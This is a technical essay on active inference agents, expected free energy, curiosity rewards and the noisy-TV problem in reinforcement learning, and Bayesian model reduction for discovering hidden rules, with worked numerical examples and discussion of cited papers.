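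Calculating the risk requires preferences that are probabilities summing to 1. The maze has four possible outcomes: a reward, a loss, and a cue pointing left or right. Log preferences of +2, −2, 0 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.776, 0.014, 0.105 and 0.105. Normalising them adds 2.254 to every G in the table, so it doesn't affect any choice.

Before the agent sees the cue, all three options have a risk of 1.561 nats. Checking the cue has no ambiguity, while each arm has 0.325 nats of ambiguity because its payout is partly random. The total is therefore 1.561 nats for the cue and 1.886 for each arm, the same difference of 0.325 as before.

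We can say that the agent went to the cue because it would learn more there, or that it went there to avoid an unpredictable payout. Both explanations are correct because the two formulas for G are algebraically identical. But a program that computes G as risk plus ambiguity never computes an information gain. It chooses based on the total, and anyone who attributes curiosity to it is interpreting that total.

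### The case for transparency

Advocates of active inference argue that such an agent is easier to explain than a neural network trained end to end. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) says that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", at least at one level, because people can access the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. The model's parts have labels, so a person who understands the model can trace what each part contributes.

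Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, connect this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's view of agency, in which an agent's beliefs and desires explain its actions because they cause them. Wilson and colleagues identify beliefs with the active inference agent's posterior and desires with its preferences. An observer can then trace the action from the updated belief through the expected free energies and the selected policy.

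The T-maze agent's record includes a belief of 0.5 for each arm, a preference for reward over loss, and scores for the options it rejected. Those scores are especially useful because people often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another. For example, the agent didn't go left immediately because the left arm was equally likely to hold a reward or a loss, and going there would have yielded 0.325 nats less information than checking the cue. Engineers can check that explanation by changing a number in the program and running it again.

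Albarracin and colleagues want agents to do some of this explaining themselves. They propose a layered model in which one level receives the beliefs of the level below as data, so that the agent can infer what it is attending to and how confident it is. They also suggest that a large language model could put these internal states into ordinary language. They do not test the architecture. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports that, in one setting, language models narrating an active inference agent gave fluent accounts that missed errors in its beliefs.

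Even a person who reads the numbers directly has to know how the engineer defined the hidden states. Wilson and colleagues also use a T-maze, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. Their agent looks only one move ahead. Visiting the cue yields one bit of information (0.693 nats). Entering an arm yields none, because the model assigns both arms to a single hidden state in which cheese and shock are equally likely. If the engineer instead made the cheese's location the hidden state, entering either arm would reveal that location with certainty and yield one bit, the same as the cue. An agent that liked cheese as much as it disliked shocks would then have no reason to visit the cue first.

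A similar problem affects Wilson and colleagues' measure of agency, empowerment, which is how much control an agent's actions give it over what it will observe next. They calculate it as 1 bit at the start, because the two arms lead to the same predicted outcomes and so count as one option. It rises to 1.585 bits after the cue, when all three actions have distinct outcomes, and falls to zero in an arm the agent can't leave. They interpret these values as intermediate, high and low agency. But they also report that in a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its own position as well. Every action then has a distinct outcome, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

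### Other agents that visit the cue

An observer who can't read the program has to rely on the agent's choices, and several different agents would choose the cue first with the same probability. One ignores information but prefers being at the cue, with a log preference of 0.325 instead of 0. Since the cue's original advantage over the arms was also 0.325 nats, this agent too visits the cue first with probability 0.41. Another agent seeks only information and has no preference for finding the reward.

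| Agent | Cue as first choice | Indicated arm after the cue | Back to the cue | Cue as first choice if the cue is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises G | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Likes the cue, ignores information | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Seeks information, has no preferences | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

An observer can identify the agent without preferences after it sees the cue, when it has nothing left to learn and chooses at random. The agent with a preference for the cue is harder to identify, because it differs from the agent that minimises G only in returning to the cue slightly more often after seeing it. An observer who watched only those later choices would need about 390 trials, on average, for the evidence to favour the correct agent by 20 to 1.

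An experiment needs fewer trials. Suppose the experimenter makes the cue point left or right at random, and both agents know this. The agent that minimises G then visits the cue first with probability 0.26, because the cue is now less informative than an arm. The incurious agent still visits it first with probability 0.41. About 60 trials would now be enough for the same odds.

Breaking the cue wouldn't distinguish an agent that values information for its own sake from one that cares only about reward but plans further ahead. If the reward-only agent considers what it would do after each possible cue, it expects a log preference of 1.6 from reading the cue and following it, compared with zero from entering an arm immediately and staying there. So it also visits the cue, and stops visiting when the cue no longer works. The goal-directed agent that heads straight for an arm must be fixing both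 of its moves in advance, so its second move can't depend on what it learns from the first.

The experimenter could separate planning from curiosity by ending every trial after one move. The cue's information would then be useless, so the planner would choose at random among the cue and the arms. The agent that minimises G would still favour the cue, because G counts information whether or not the agent can use it.

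Exploration in general is also weak evidence that an agent is minimising expected free energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared, an agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had any, and an agent that ran out of energy died. One agent minimised G. Another followed the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep as many future courses of action open as possible, with no preferences about outcomes and no term for information. This second agent explored widely and often switched between the two sources, while the active inference agent mostly stayed near one. Staying there served both parts of G because the agent could eat and keep checking whether the food was still there.

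### Why choices don't settle beliefs and preferences

A result from statistics shows how general this difficulty is. In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied rules for deciding under uncertainty. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. According to the complete class theorem, when the number of states is finite, every admissible rule is optimal for an agent with some prior belief about those states.

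An observer who assumes a set of preferences can therefore find beliefs that make any sensible pattern of choices look rational. The theorem guarantees only that such beliefs exist, not that the agent has them. If the observer doesn't know the preferences either, many combinations of beliefs and preferences will fit, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and a change in one can offset a change in the other.

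Two agents that choose by preference alone can have the same choice probabilities in the maze even if their beliefs and preferences differ. For example, Ana's robot assigns probability 1 to the reward being on the left, and its log preferences are +2 for a reward and −2 for a loss. Ben's robot assigns the left a probability of only 0.75, but its log preferences are +4 and −4. For Ben's robot, the probability of a reward in the left arm is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the arm's expected log preference is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6. For Ana's robot, it is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2, which is also 1.6. The right arm's expected log preference is −1.6 for both robots.

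As with the broken cue, an intervention can distinguish the two robots. If a reliable cue shows both robots that the reward is on the left, the left arm's expected log preference rises to 3.2 for Ben's robot and stays at 1.6 for Ana's. This works because the experimenter knows how the cue affects each robot's belief. Without an assumption like this, observing more of the same choices would not help.

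The transparency claim is therefore much stronger for someone who can read the program than for someone who can only observe its behaviour. Wilson and colleagues propose using active inference for "computational phenotyping", a practice from psychiatry in which researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain it. They want to extend this to AI systems, including those not built with active inference. For those systems, the beliefs and preferences would belong to the researcher's model, and the researcher would need separate evidence that the system contains anything like them.

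Wilson and colleagues also write that an active inference agent is guaranteed to be rational given its generative model. They attribute any strange behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model. The complete class theorem suggests that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because so much behaviour is rational under some choice of beliefs and preferences. Calling an action rational in this sense therefore explains little until someone has established the agent's beliefs and preferences.

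### Does the theory require G?

Supporters often present the agent's curiosity as a consequence of the free energy principle, not a feature that engineers added. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct the usual argument in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. If an agent minimises free energy in everything it does, it must also do so when it chooses policies. An agent that didn't expect its policies to minimise free energy in the future would choose ones that didn't, and so it wouldn't be a free-energy-minimising agent. It must therefore choose policies that do.

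Millidge and colleagues object that this argument doesn't specify how to measure the free energy of a future that hasn't happened. The measure they consider most natural, the free energy of the future (FEF), differs from G by one term:

FEF = E[ ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s) ]

G = E[ ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s) ]

Here p̃(o,s) is the agent's model of the world, biased towards the outcomes the agent prefers. The FEF uses the belief the agent would have after the outcome, as variational free energy does, while G uses the belief it would have before. Subtracting the expected information gain from the FEF gives G, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that G contains the information-gain term by construction.

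The FEF is never lower than the surprisal the agent expects under its preferences, just as F is never lower than the surprisal. G is usually lower than that expected surprisal. In the maze, before the agent checks the cue, the expected surprisal is 2.254 nats for every option, while G is 1.561 nats for checking the cue and 1.886 nats for entering an arm. An agent that lowers G by gaining more information moves G further from the expected surprisal it was supposed to approximate.

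With exact beliefs, the FEF is 2.254 for the cue and for both arms, so an agent that minimised it would choose at random. Millidge and colleagues argue that the FEF actively discourages exploration, because they can rearrange it into an accuracy term plus a penalty on information gain. In this maze the two effects cancel, leaving the agent indifferent.

Millidge and colleagues suggest another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. They consider it better founded than G, and it includes the same information gain. But it also favours outcomes that are unpredictable even when the agent knows the hidden state. In the maze, this gives each arm a bonus of 0.325 nats, which exactly offsets the cue's advantage, so an agent with this objective would also choose its first move at random.

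*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) offers a derivation of expected free energy from the free energy principle. For systems whose own states, including those of their sensors, have almost no random fluctuations, Friston and colleagues prove that the improbability of the system's behaviour has the form of an expected free energy, with risk and ambiguity terms. However, ambiguity is always at its minimum in these systems. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant as a description of them, and say that applications keep it so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations.

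Friston and colleagues concede that sensory noise can sometimes be treated as a further hidden cause in the environment. This matters for the T-maze, where ambiguity accounts for the whole difference between the cue and the arms. If the randomness in an arm's reward were modeled as a hidden state, entering the arm would reveal that state too. The arm's information gain would rise from 0.368 to 0.693, and the agent would again have no reason to prefer the cue.

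More recent work has not settled the question. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines two definitions of G. The first measures risk over observations, as in the maze, and according to the paper, nobody has yet given it a rigorous mathematical justification. The second measures risk over hidden states and has a justification, but only two of the four common formulas for G follow from this definition.

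Champion and colleagues can recover all four formulas from the observation-based definition if hidden states generate preferred outcomes in the same way as they generate real ones. When observations are noisy, this condition limits what an agent may prefer. In the maze, log preferences of +2 for a reward and −2 for a loss make a reward about 55 times as probable as a loss, but even the better arm produces rewards only nine times as often as losses. No mixture of the maze's hidden states could generate those preferences, although they are ordinary for an agent that wants a reward.

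Kenny's method avoids the problem because it doesn't use expected free energy. It minimises a divergence that differs from one version of expected free energy only by an extra entropy term, but active inference researchers have not used that version. He argues that the usual versions depend on approximations that his method doesn't need. His agent still acts to fulfil its predictions, so expected free energy is not essential to active inference.

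Other researchers derive the information-seeking behaviour differently. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, points out that averaging over outcomes the agent hasn't seen destroys the divergence structure that standard inference algorithms rely on. He starts from an objective that keeps this structure, then requires the agent's actions to provide at least a certain amount of information. For one particular strength of that requirement, the solution matches expected free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) gets a similar effect by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. It tests them in a T-maze where the agent can move only between neighbouring locations, so it must plan further ahead to reach the cue.

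Whatever its mathematical origin, G is part of the cause of the agent's visit to the cue. The program computed G for the cue and the arms, and if an engineer removed the information term, the agent's first choice would become random. The dispute over G's origin affects the more ambitious explanation that the agent looked for information because any agent that minimises free energy must. Agents built on the alternative objectives from Millidge and colleagues could have the same beliefs and preferences and still not seek out the cue, so a full explanation of the visit has to include the engineer's choice of objective.

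## Curious agents and the noisy television

The maze agent visits the cue because its objective rewards gaining information. Reinforcement-learning engineers have often produced curiosity more simply, by rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict the result of each action, and it gets a larger reward when the prediction is worse. This is the opposite of active inference, in which an agent acts to lower its prediction error. Rewarding errors makes sense because a model usually predicts badly where it has had little practice, so the reward sends the agent to unfamiliar places.

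The problem is that some things stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them. The standard example is a television showing white noise, where every image is new and unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the reward and the problem to 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

### An agent with a remote control

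Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested the problem in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom. The only outside reward was for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. An agent with an added reward for errors in predicting pixels learned the task without noise, but struggled when the researchers covered 40 percent of its view with white noise. The noise presumably made every place look about equally surprising, since it filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went. It therefore couldn't have drawn the agent to any particular place.

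Pathak and colleagues' own agent still got a perfect score. It predicted features of the image instead of pixels, and it learned those features by guessing which action had led from one view to the next. White noise doesn't help with that guess, so the features didn't encode it. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the goal. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on what the curiosity reward measured, not only on having an extra reward.

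In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) let the agent control the noise. The reward was the surprisal of the next observation's features, in practice a squared prediction error. With no other reward, agents using Pathak's features outscored random play in 75 percent of 48 Atari games. In a nine-room maze, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

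The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak's features no longer protected the agent, because what appeared on the screen now depended on its own actions. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model wouldn't help. The average reward for watching a random event would then be its entropy, so the agent would seek out the most random events available.

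### Noise and ignorance

Raw prediction error combines randomness that more data can't remove (aleatoric uncertainty) with ignorance that more data can remove (epistemic uncertainty). For example, an agent might know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. Surprisal here is in bits, using logarithms to base 2.

The fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. For the other coin, let θ be the unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent's probability of heads is the average of θ, which is also 1/2, so the surprisal is again 1 bit.

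The two tosses differ in what they teach. Nothing can change the agent's belief about the fair coin, so the information gain is 0. For the other coin, Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by the likelihood θ and divides by 1/2, which gives a posterior density of 2θ. The information gain is the divergence of this belief from the flat one:

∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.279 bits

Tails gives the same figure by symmetry, so 0.279 bits is also the expected information gain before the toss.

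The remaining 0.721 bits are noise, the average surprisal that would be left if the agent knew the bias. This is the same split as in the maze, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using it to reward useful exploration over watching random events. Four cases, in bits, show how differently the same total can divide:

| Coin | Average surprisal | Noise | Expected information gain |
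|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows it is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown bias, first toss | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Unknown bias, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Either two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for its surprisal would have no preference among these coins, and it would keep earning reward indefinitely from any except the last. A screen with a thousand random black or white pixels is like a thousand fair coins, because every image has 1,000 bits of surprisal and nothing to learn.

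*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists two causes of large prediction errors besides noise and lack of data: the model may be too limited or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find a good model. As an example of the first, a coin that alternates between heads and tails looks random to a model that ignores the order of the tosses.

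### Several quantities called surprise

The coins also show the difference between two meanings of "surprise". Shannon surprise is another name for surprisal, so it depends only on the probability the agent assigned to the observation. Bayesian surprise is how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs, measured here by the same divergence as information gain.

Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise can rank events in opposite orders. If an agent knows that a coin lands heads once in a hundred tosses, heads has a Shannon surprise of 6.64 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero. The first toss of the coin with unknown bias has a lower Shannon surprise (1 bit) but a higher Bayesian surprise (0.279 bits).

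*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from the literature and sorts them by what they measure: a mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for the agent's confidence, or the size of the belief update. In the paper's example, someone expects a warm morning from the forecast and opens the curtains to see fresh snow. The surprise might lie in the failed prediction or in having to trust the forecast less.

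Some of these definitions always rise and fall together, so no experiment could tell them apart. Others move in opposite directions, as Modirshanechi and colleagues show for Shannon surprise and Bayes factor surprise. Bayes factor surprise divides an observation's probability under the agent's original prior by its probability under the current belief. A high ratio suggests that the environment has changed and the agent should start again from its prior.

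Suppose an agent watching a machine thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone has just reset it. Without a reset, a red light and a blue light each have a probability of 5 percent. A reset raises the probability of red to 50 percent and leaves blue at 5 percent.

| Light | Overall probability | Shannon surprise (bits) | Bayes factor surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.095 | 3.40 | 10 |
| Blue | 0.05 | 4.32 | 1 |

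The agent could be called "more surprised" by the blue light because it is less probable, or by the red light because it points to a reset. The comparison has no definite meaning until the programmer specifies the formula for surprise.

### What later methods reward

Burda and colleagues tried to remove the noise by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method, random network distillation (RND), passes each observation through a neural network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict the output. The same observation always gives the same output, so the second network never has to predict anything random. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. But a noisy television keeps producing observations that the second network has never seen, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that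 RND has the same problem when the observations themselves are noisy.

Another approach trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. With enough data on a noisy screen, the models should settle on the same average prediction, so the disagreement disappears even though the errors remain. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes such ensembles as a way to estimate information gain. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds the disagreement to a planner's score as an exploration bonus, but cautions that disagreement can be an imprecise measure of the actual uncertainty.

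A third group of methods follows an early proposal by Schmidhuber to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The fall is hard to measure because a single noisy observation can make a model look better by chance. In an experiment in *Curiosity-Critic*, agents explored a grid of random and learnable cells. The model of an agent rewarded for the one-step fall in error finished with an average error of 2.94, worse than the 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

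*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reduces this problem with a second network that predicts the average error the previous version of the model would make. The reward is this expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. In one test, a picture of a handwritten 0 was always followed by itself, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both fell to about zero after 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and favoured the random digits in the meantime.

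Hou and colleagues also compared methods on a version of the mountain-car problem in which an extra action freezes the car and returns random observations. The table shows how much of the environment each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
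| RND error | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but without noise it covered less ground than several other methods. With noise, its lead over disagreement is also smaller than the spread between runs. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least proportional to it. The proof sets no upper limit on the reward, so a large reward could still accompany a small gain.

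*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) applies the same standard to agents built on language models. It identifies four features of computational curiosity: the agent has a model that predicts its environment, updates that model during the interaction, receives a reward based on the model's improvement, and takes that reward into account when choosing actions.

### Information gain and its limits

Active inference includes information gain directly in expected free energy, G. If an agent has no preference between heads and tails, G is 1 bit for tossing the coin it knows is fair and 0.721 bits for tossing the coin with unknown bias. The agent therefore favours the unknown coin, which has the lower G, but this advantage fades as the agent learns the bias. Some versions of G have a separate term for information gained about fixed parameters of the model, such as a coin's bias, rather than about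 states that change over time. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) calls this term novelty.

Simulations support the distinction. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tinker, Doya and Tani compared two kinds of curiosity within the free energy framework. Agents curious about prediction errors were vulnerable to noisy observations, while agents curious about hidden states were more robust.

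Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a similar result for a machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off, and playing with the display, which follows a known random rule. Both choices give 2 bits of surprisal at startup, but inspecting gives 1 bit of information about the alarm and playing gives none. If the agent plays, the display keeps producing random colours, so an agent rewarded for Shannon surprise always prefers to play, however much it discounts future rewards, while an agent rewarded for information gain inspects.

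The agent no longer prefers to inspect if it adds up its gains over unlimited time without discounting. An agent that waits learns 2 bits on average in the long run, the same as one that inspects, although it can never be certain that the alarm will stay silent forever, however long it has been silent.

How an agent measures a change in belief also affects what it chooses to learn. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. The first option provides 4 bits of information and the second provides 3. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent prefers the second option even though it learns less.

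Information gain can also reward noise if the engineer models the noise as a hidden state, as with the random payouts in the maze. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. If the hidden state is the face that comes up, every throw removes ln 6 nats (2.58 bits) of uncertainty, and the thousandth throw provides as much information as the first. A television would trap an active inference agent in the same way if the agent's model treated each random image as a new hidden state.

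An agent can also make the opposite mistake and overlook what it has yet to learn. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that existing uncertainty estimates, which researchers derive from a model's predictions, remain low for things the model has never experienced. An agent guided by such an estimate would have no reason to investigate them.

An agent that does perfect Bayesian inference can still get stuck on noise if its model wrongly treats the noise as learnable. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent believes that someone swaps it for another coin of unknown bias before every toss. The agent then treats every toss as the first toss of a new coin and expects to gain 0.279 bits of information from it. After each toss it calculates that it gained exactly that much, so it keeps watching. A reward for learning progress would be zero on average, because the agent's predictions never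 improve.

The tosses can't correct the agent's belief. The "always fair" and "swapped every time" models both give heads a probability of one half on every toss, so any given sequence of results has the same surprisal under both. The models differ only in how much information each toss is supposed to provide.

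## Agents that revise their own model of a rule or a game

Most rival models give the same data different probabilities, and an agent can use the difference to choose between them. The "always fair" and "swapped every time" coins are an exception. The probability that a whole model gives to the data is called its model evidence.

Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten results has probability 1/1024. If the bias θ is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of a particular sequence with eight heads is an average over all possible biases:

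∫₀¹ θ⁸ (1 − θ)² dθ = 8! 2! / 11! = 1/495

The unknown-bias model assigns the sequence about twice the probability that the other model does, so its log evidence is higher by ln(1024/495), or 0.73 nats. An agent that began with even odds between the two models would now give the unknown-bias model a probability of 0.67.

The more flexible model includes a bias of 0.8, which fits these tosses very well, but it also spreads probability over biases that fit them badly, so its evidence isn't always higher. After five heads in ten tosses, its evidence would be 1/2772, and the fair-coin model's log evidence would be 1.00 nats higher.

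### Scoring a rival from beliefs already held

Bayesian model reduction lets an agent compare models without keeping every toss and recalculating the evidence for each model. It works when the alternative models differ from the agent's current model only in their priors. The fair-coin model meets this condition because it is the current model with a prior that puts all its weight on θ = 1/2.

Bayes' rule implies that

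p(o|θ) / p(o) = p(θ|o) / p(θ)

At θ = 1/2, the left-hand side is the fair coin's evidence divided by that of the unknown-bias model, and the right-hand side is the agent's posterior density divided by its prior density. The prior density was 1, and after the ten tosses the posterior density is 495/1024, or 0.48. The logarithm of their ratio is −0.73, the same difference calculated above, and the agent got it without looking at the tosses again.

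Statisticians call this shortcut the Savage–Dickey method. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version for agents whose beliefs are tables of counts. A flat prior on the coin corresponds to one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so after the tosses the counts are 9 and 3. A rival model in which the coin is probably close to fair might start from counts of 10 and 10. The agent subtracts its own prior counts from 9 and 3 and adds the rival's, which gives 18 and 12. The rival's evidence is then B(18,12)/B(10,10), where B is the beta function. This equals 1/674, which is between the values for the other two models. The calculation takes so little computation that an agent can score dozens of rivals at every step.

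### Three balls and a hidden rule

Friston and colleagues built an agent that uses these scores to decide what to look at. On each trial, each of three balls is randomly red, green or blue. The agent sees only the ball it is looking at. It can name a colour, and it then receives the feedback "correct" or "incorrect".

Under the hidden rule, the correct answer is the left ball's colour if the centre ball is red, the right ball's colour if the centre ball is blue, and green if the centre ball is green. Each trial has six time steps, and the agent can move its gaze and name a colour in the same step.

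An agent that knows the rule looks at the centre ball, then at whichever ball the centre indicates, and names that ball's colour until the trial ends. In one simulated trial, the agent had already found the answer, red, and kept naming it while looking at the one ball it hadn't seen. That ball couldn't affect the answer, but expected free energy (G) still favoured learning its colour.

The agent that has to discover the rule starts out knowing that the balls keep their colours during a trial and what it will see if it looks left. The only thing missing from its model is how the feedback depends on the colours of the balls, the colour it names and where it is looking.

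Each of the 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and choice can be labelled correct or incorrect, which gives 2^432 possible rules. If each arrangement of balls has exactly one winning combination of gaze and choice, about 3 × 10^32 rules remain, which is still far too many. Friston and colleagues therefore assume that the answer is always the colour of one of the balls, and that a single ball's colour determines which one. Any of the three balls could be the deciding one, and each of its three colours could indicate any of the three positions. That gives 27 possibilities for each deciding ball, or 81 rules in total.

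Some of the 81 are duplicates. "The left ball's colour is always correct" appears three times, because any of the three balls can be the deciding ball when its colour makes no difference. If that were the true rule, no observation could distinguish the three copies, so none could reach a probability above one third.

### Choosing the most informative look

The agent's initial belief is an average of the 81 rules. Each time it receives feedback, it adds to the counts for the situation it believes it is in, and model reduction turns the updated table into a probability for every rule. Before acting, the agent predicts the feedback from each possible next move, adds that prediction to the table provisionally, and calculates how far the probabilities of the rules would shift. This gives the expected information gain about rules, which enters G beside three other terms:

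G = − gain(rules) − gain(parameters) − gain(states) − E[ ln p_C(o) ]

The states are the colours of the balls, and the parameters are the entries in the feedback table. The parameter term favours situations the agent has rarely met, and the last term represents the agent's preferences.

Suppose two equally probable rules remain, and they disagree only when the centre ball is blue. In that case, the answer is the right ball's colour under one rule and the left ball's under the other. The agent has seen a blue centre ball and is considering whether to answer green.

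| What the agent has seen | Expected information about the rule (nats) |
|---|---|
| Blue centre ball only | 0 |
| Blue centre, green right | 0.318 |
| Blue centre, green right, red left | 0.693 |

If the agent has seen only the centre ball, green has a one-in-three chance of being correct under either rule, so the feedback favours neither. Once it has seen all three balls, the feedback shows which rule applies. Curiosity about the balls' colours therefore makes later feedback more informative about the rule.

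The agent commits to a rule when the log odds of that rule against all the others together exceed 16 nats, or about 8.9 million to one. By that standard, the agent would need about 95 coin tosses with the same proportion of heads to reject the fair-coin model. Once it commits, it replaces its table of counts with the winning rule's.

In the run that Friston and colleagues describe in most detail, this happened on the eighteenth trial. Until then, the agent named a colour on nearly every move and was often wrong. Afterwards, it gave as many correct answers as it could and made no mistakes. They call this an "aha moment", but part of the change comes from the program's design. Before the agent commits, it has no preference between correct and incorrect feedback. Once it commits, the program gives it log preferences of +2 for correct and −6 for incorrect, and lets it plan two moves ahead.

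### What happens without curiosity

Friston and colleagues then removed parts of G and repeated 64 games with the same sequences of balls. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

| What the agent seeks information about | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, parameters and ball colours | 19.4 | 150 |
| Ball colours only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
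| Nothing (random behaviour) | about half the games unsolved after 64 trials | 51 |

Information-seeking clearly caused the faster discoveries. The full agent was slower than the agent that sought information only about ball colours in at most five of the 64 games. But the paper's new term is information gain about rules, and none of the 64-game comparisons removed only that term. A single run did, and one sequence of balls is weak evidence of how much the term contributes by itself. In that run, the full agent committed to a rule on trial 18, while the agent without information gain about rules still had two plausible rules after 32 trials. An agent that sought information only about ball colours ended with two equally plausible rules and had nearly committed to a wrong one after 15 trials.

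The full agent also made a serious mistake in one of the 64 games, where it committed to a wrong rule on the sixth trial. If odds of 8.9 million to one were accurate, the chance of one such error in 64 games would be below one in a thousand, so the scores probably overstate the evidence. This is possibly because the agent adds to its counts based on its beliefs about the balls, including balls it hasn't seen, and model reduction treats those counts as if they were observations.

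### Only the rules on the list

The program itself computes the log odds and commits to a rule when they cross the threshold, so they are part of how the agent decides rather than an observer's interpretation. A different threshold would change when it commits and sometimes which rule it chooses. The table shows which rules were still plausible at a given moment and which feedback eliminated the others, so it explains the choice more directly than most agents do.

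But the explanation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose that in the coin example all eight heads came before both tails. Order doesn't affect the probability under either the fair-coin model or the unknown-bias model, so the evidence is still 1/1024 and 1/495. A third model, in which someone swaps the coin for another of unknown bias at some unknown point in the sequence, gives these results a probability of about 1/135. The 0.73 nats in favour of an unknown bias are correct, but they compare only the first two models, so they can't show that a third explains the results better.

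The same could happen with the balls. Friston and colleagues mention a possible rule under which an answer counts only while the agent is looking at its starting position. None of the 81 rules has that form. An agent facing it would still calculate odds, and one wrong rule could seem far more likely than the other 80 because they fit even worse. To notice the problem, an observer would have to check how well the leading rule predicts the feedback, not just how far it leads.

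Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced rule discovery to finding one mapping in a game whose workings the agent already knows. They add that in a fuller solution, the agent would first have to learn those workings from raw input such as pixels.

### AXIOM, a player that adds parts to its model

Several of the same researchers had already built an agent that learns simple video games from pixels, without neural networks or a list of candidate rules (Heins and colleagues, 2025, *AXIOM*). It models each game with mixture models, which explain each observation as coming from one of several components, and it adds components as it plays.

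A ball falling towards a paddle involves all four mixture models. The slot model groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into an object. The identity model assigns the object to a type by its colour and shape. The transition model is a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share. Each motion is a linear formula for an object's next position. The recurrent model predicts the next motion and reward from the object's position and type, its distance from its nearest neighbour and the player's action. It can learn, for example, that a ball close to the paddle switches from falling to bouncing.

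All four grow by the same rule. For each new observation y, the program calculates how probable y is under every existing component, and adds a component when

max E[ ln p(y | component) ] < ln p₀(y) + ln α

The left-hand side is the score of the best existing component. On the right, p₀(y) is the probability of y under a component that has learned nothing yet, and α is a number the engineers choose. Larger values of α make growth more likely.

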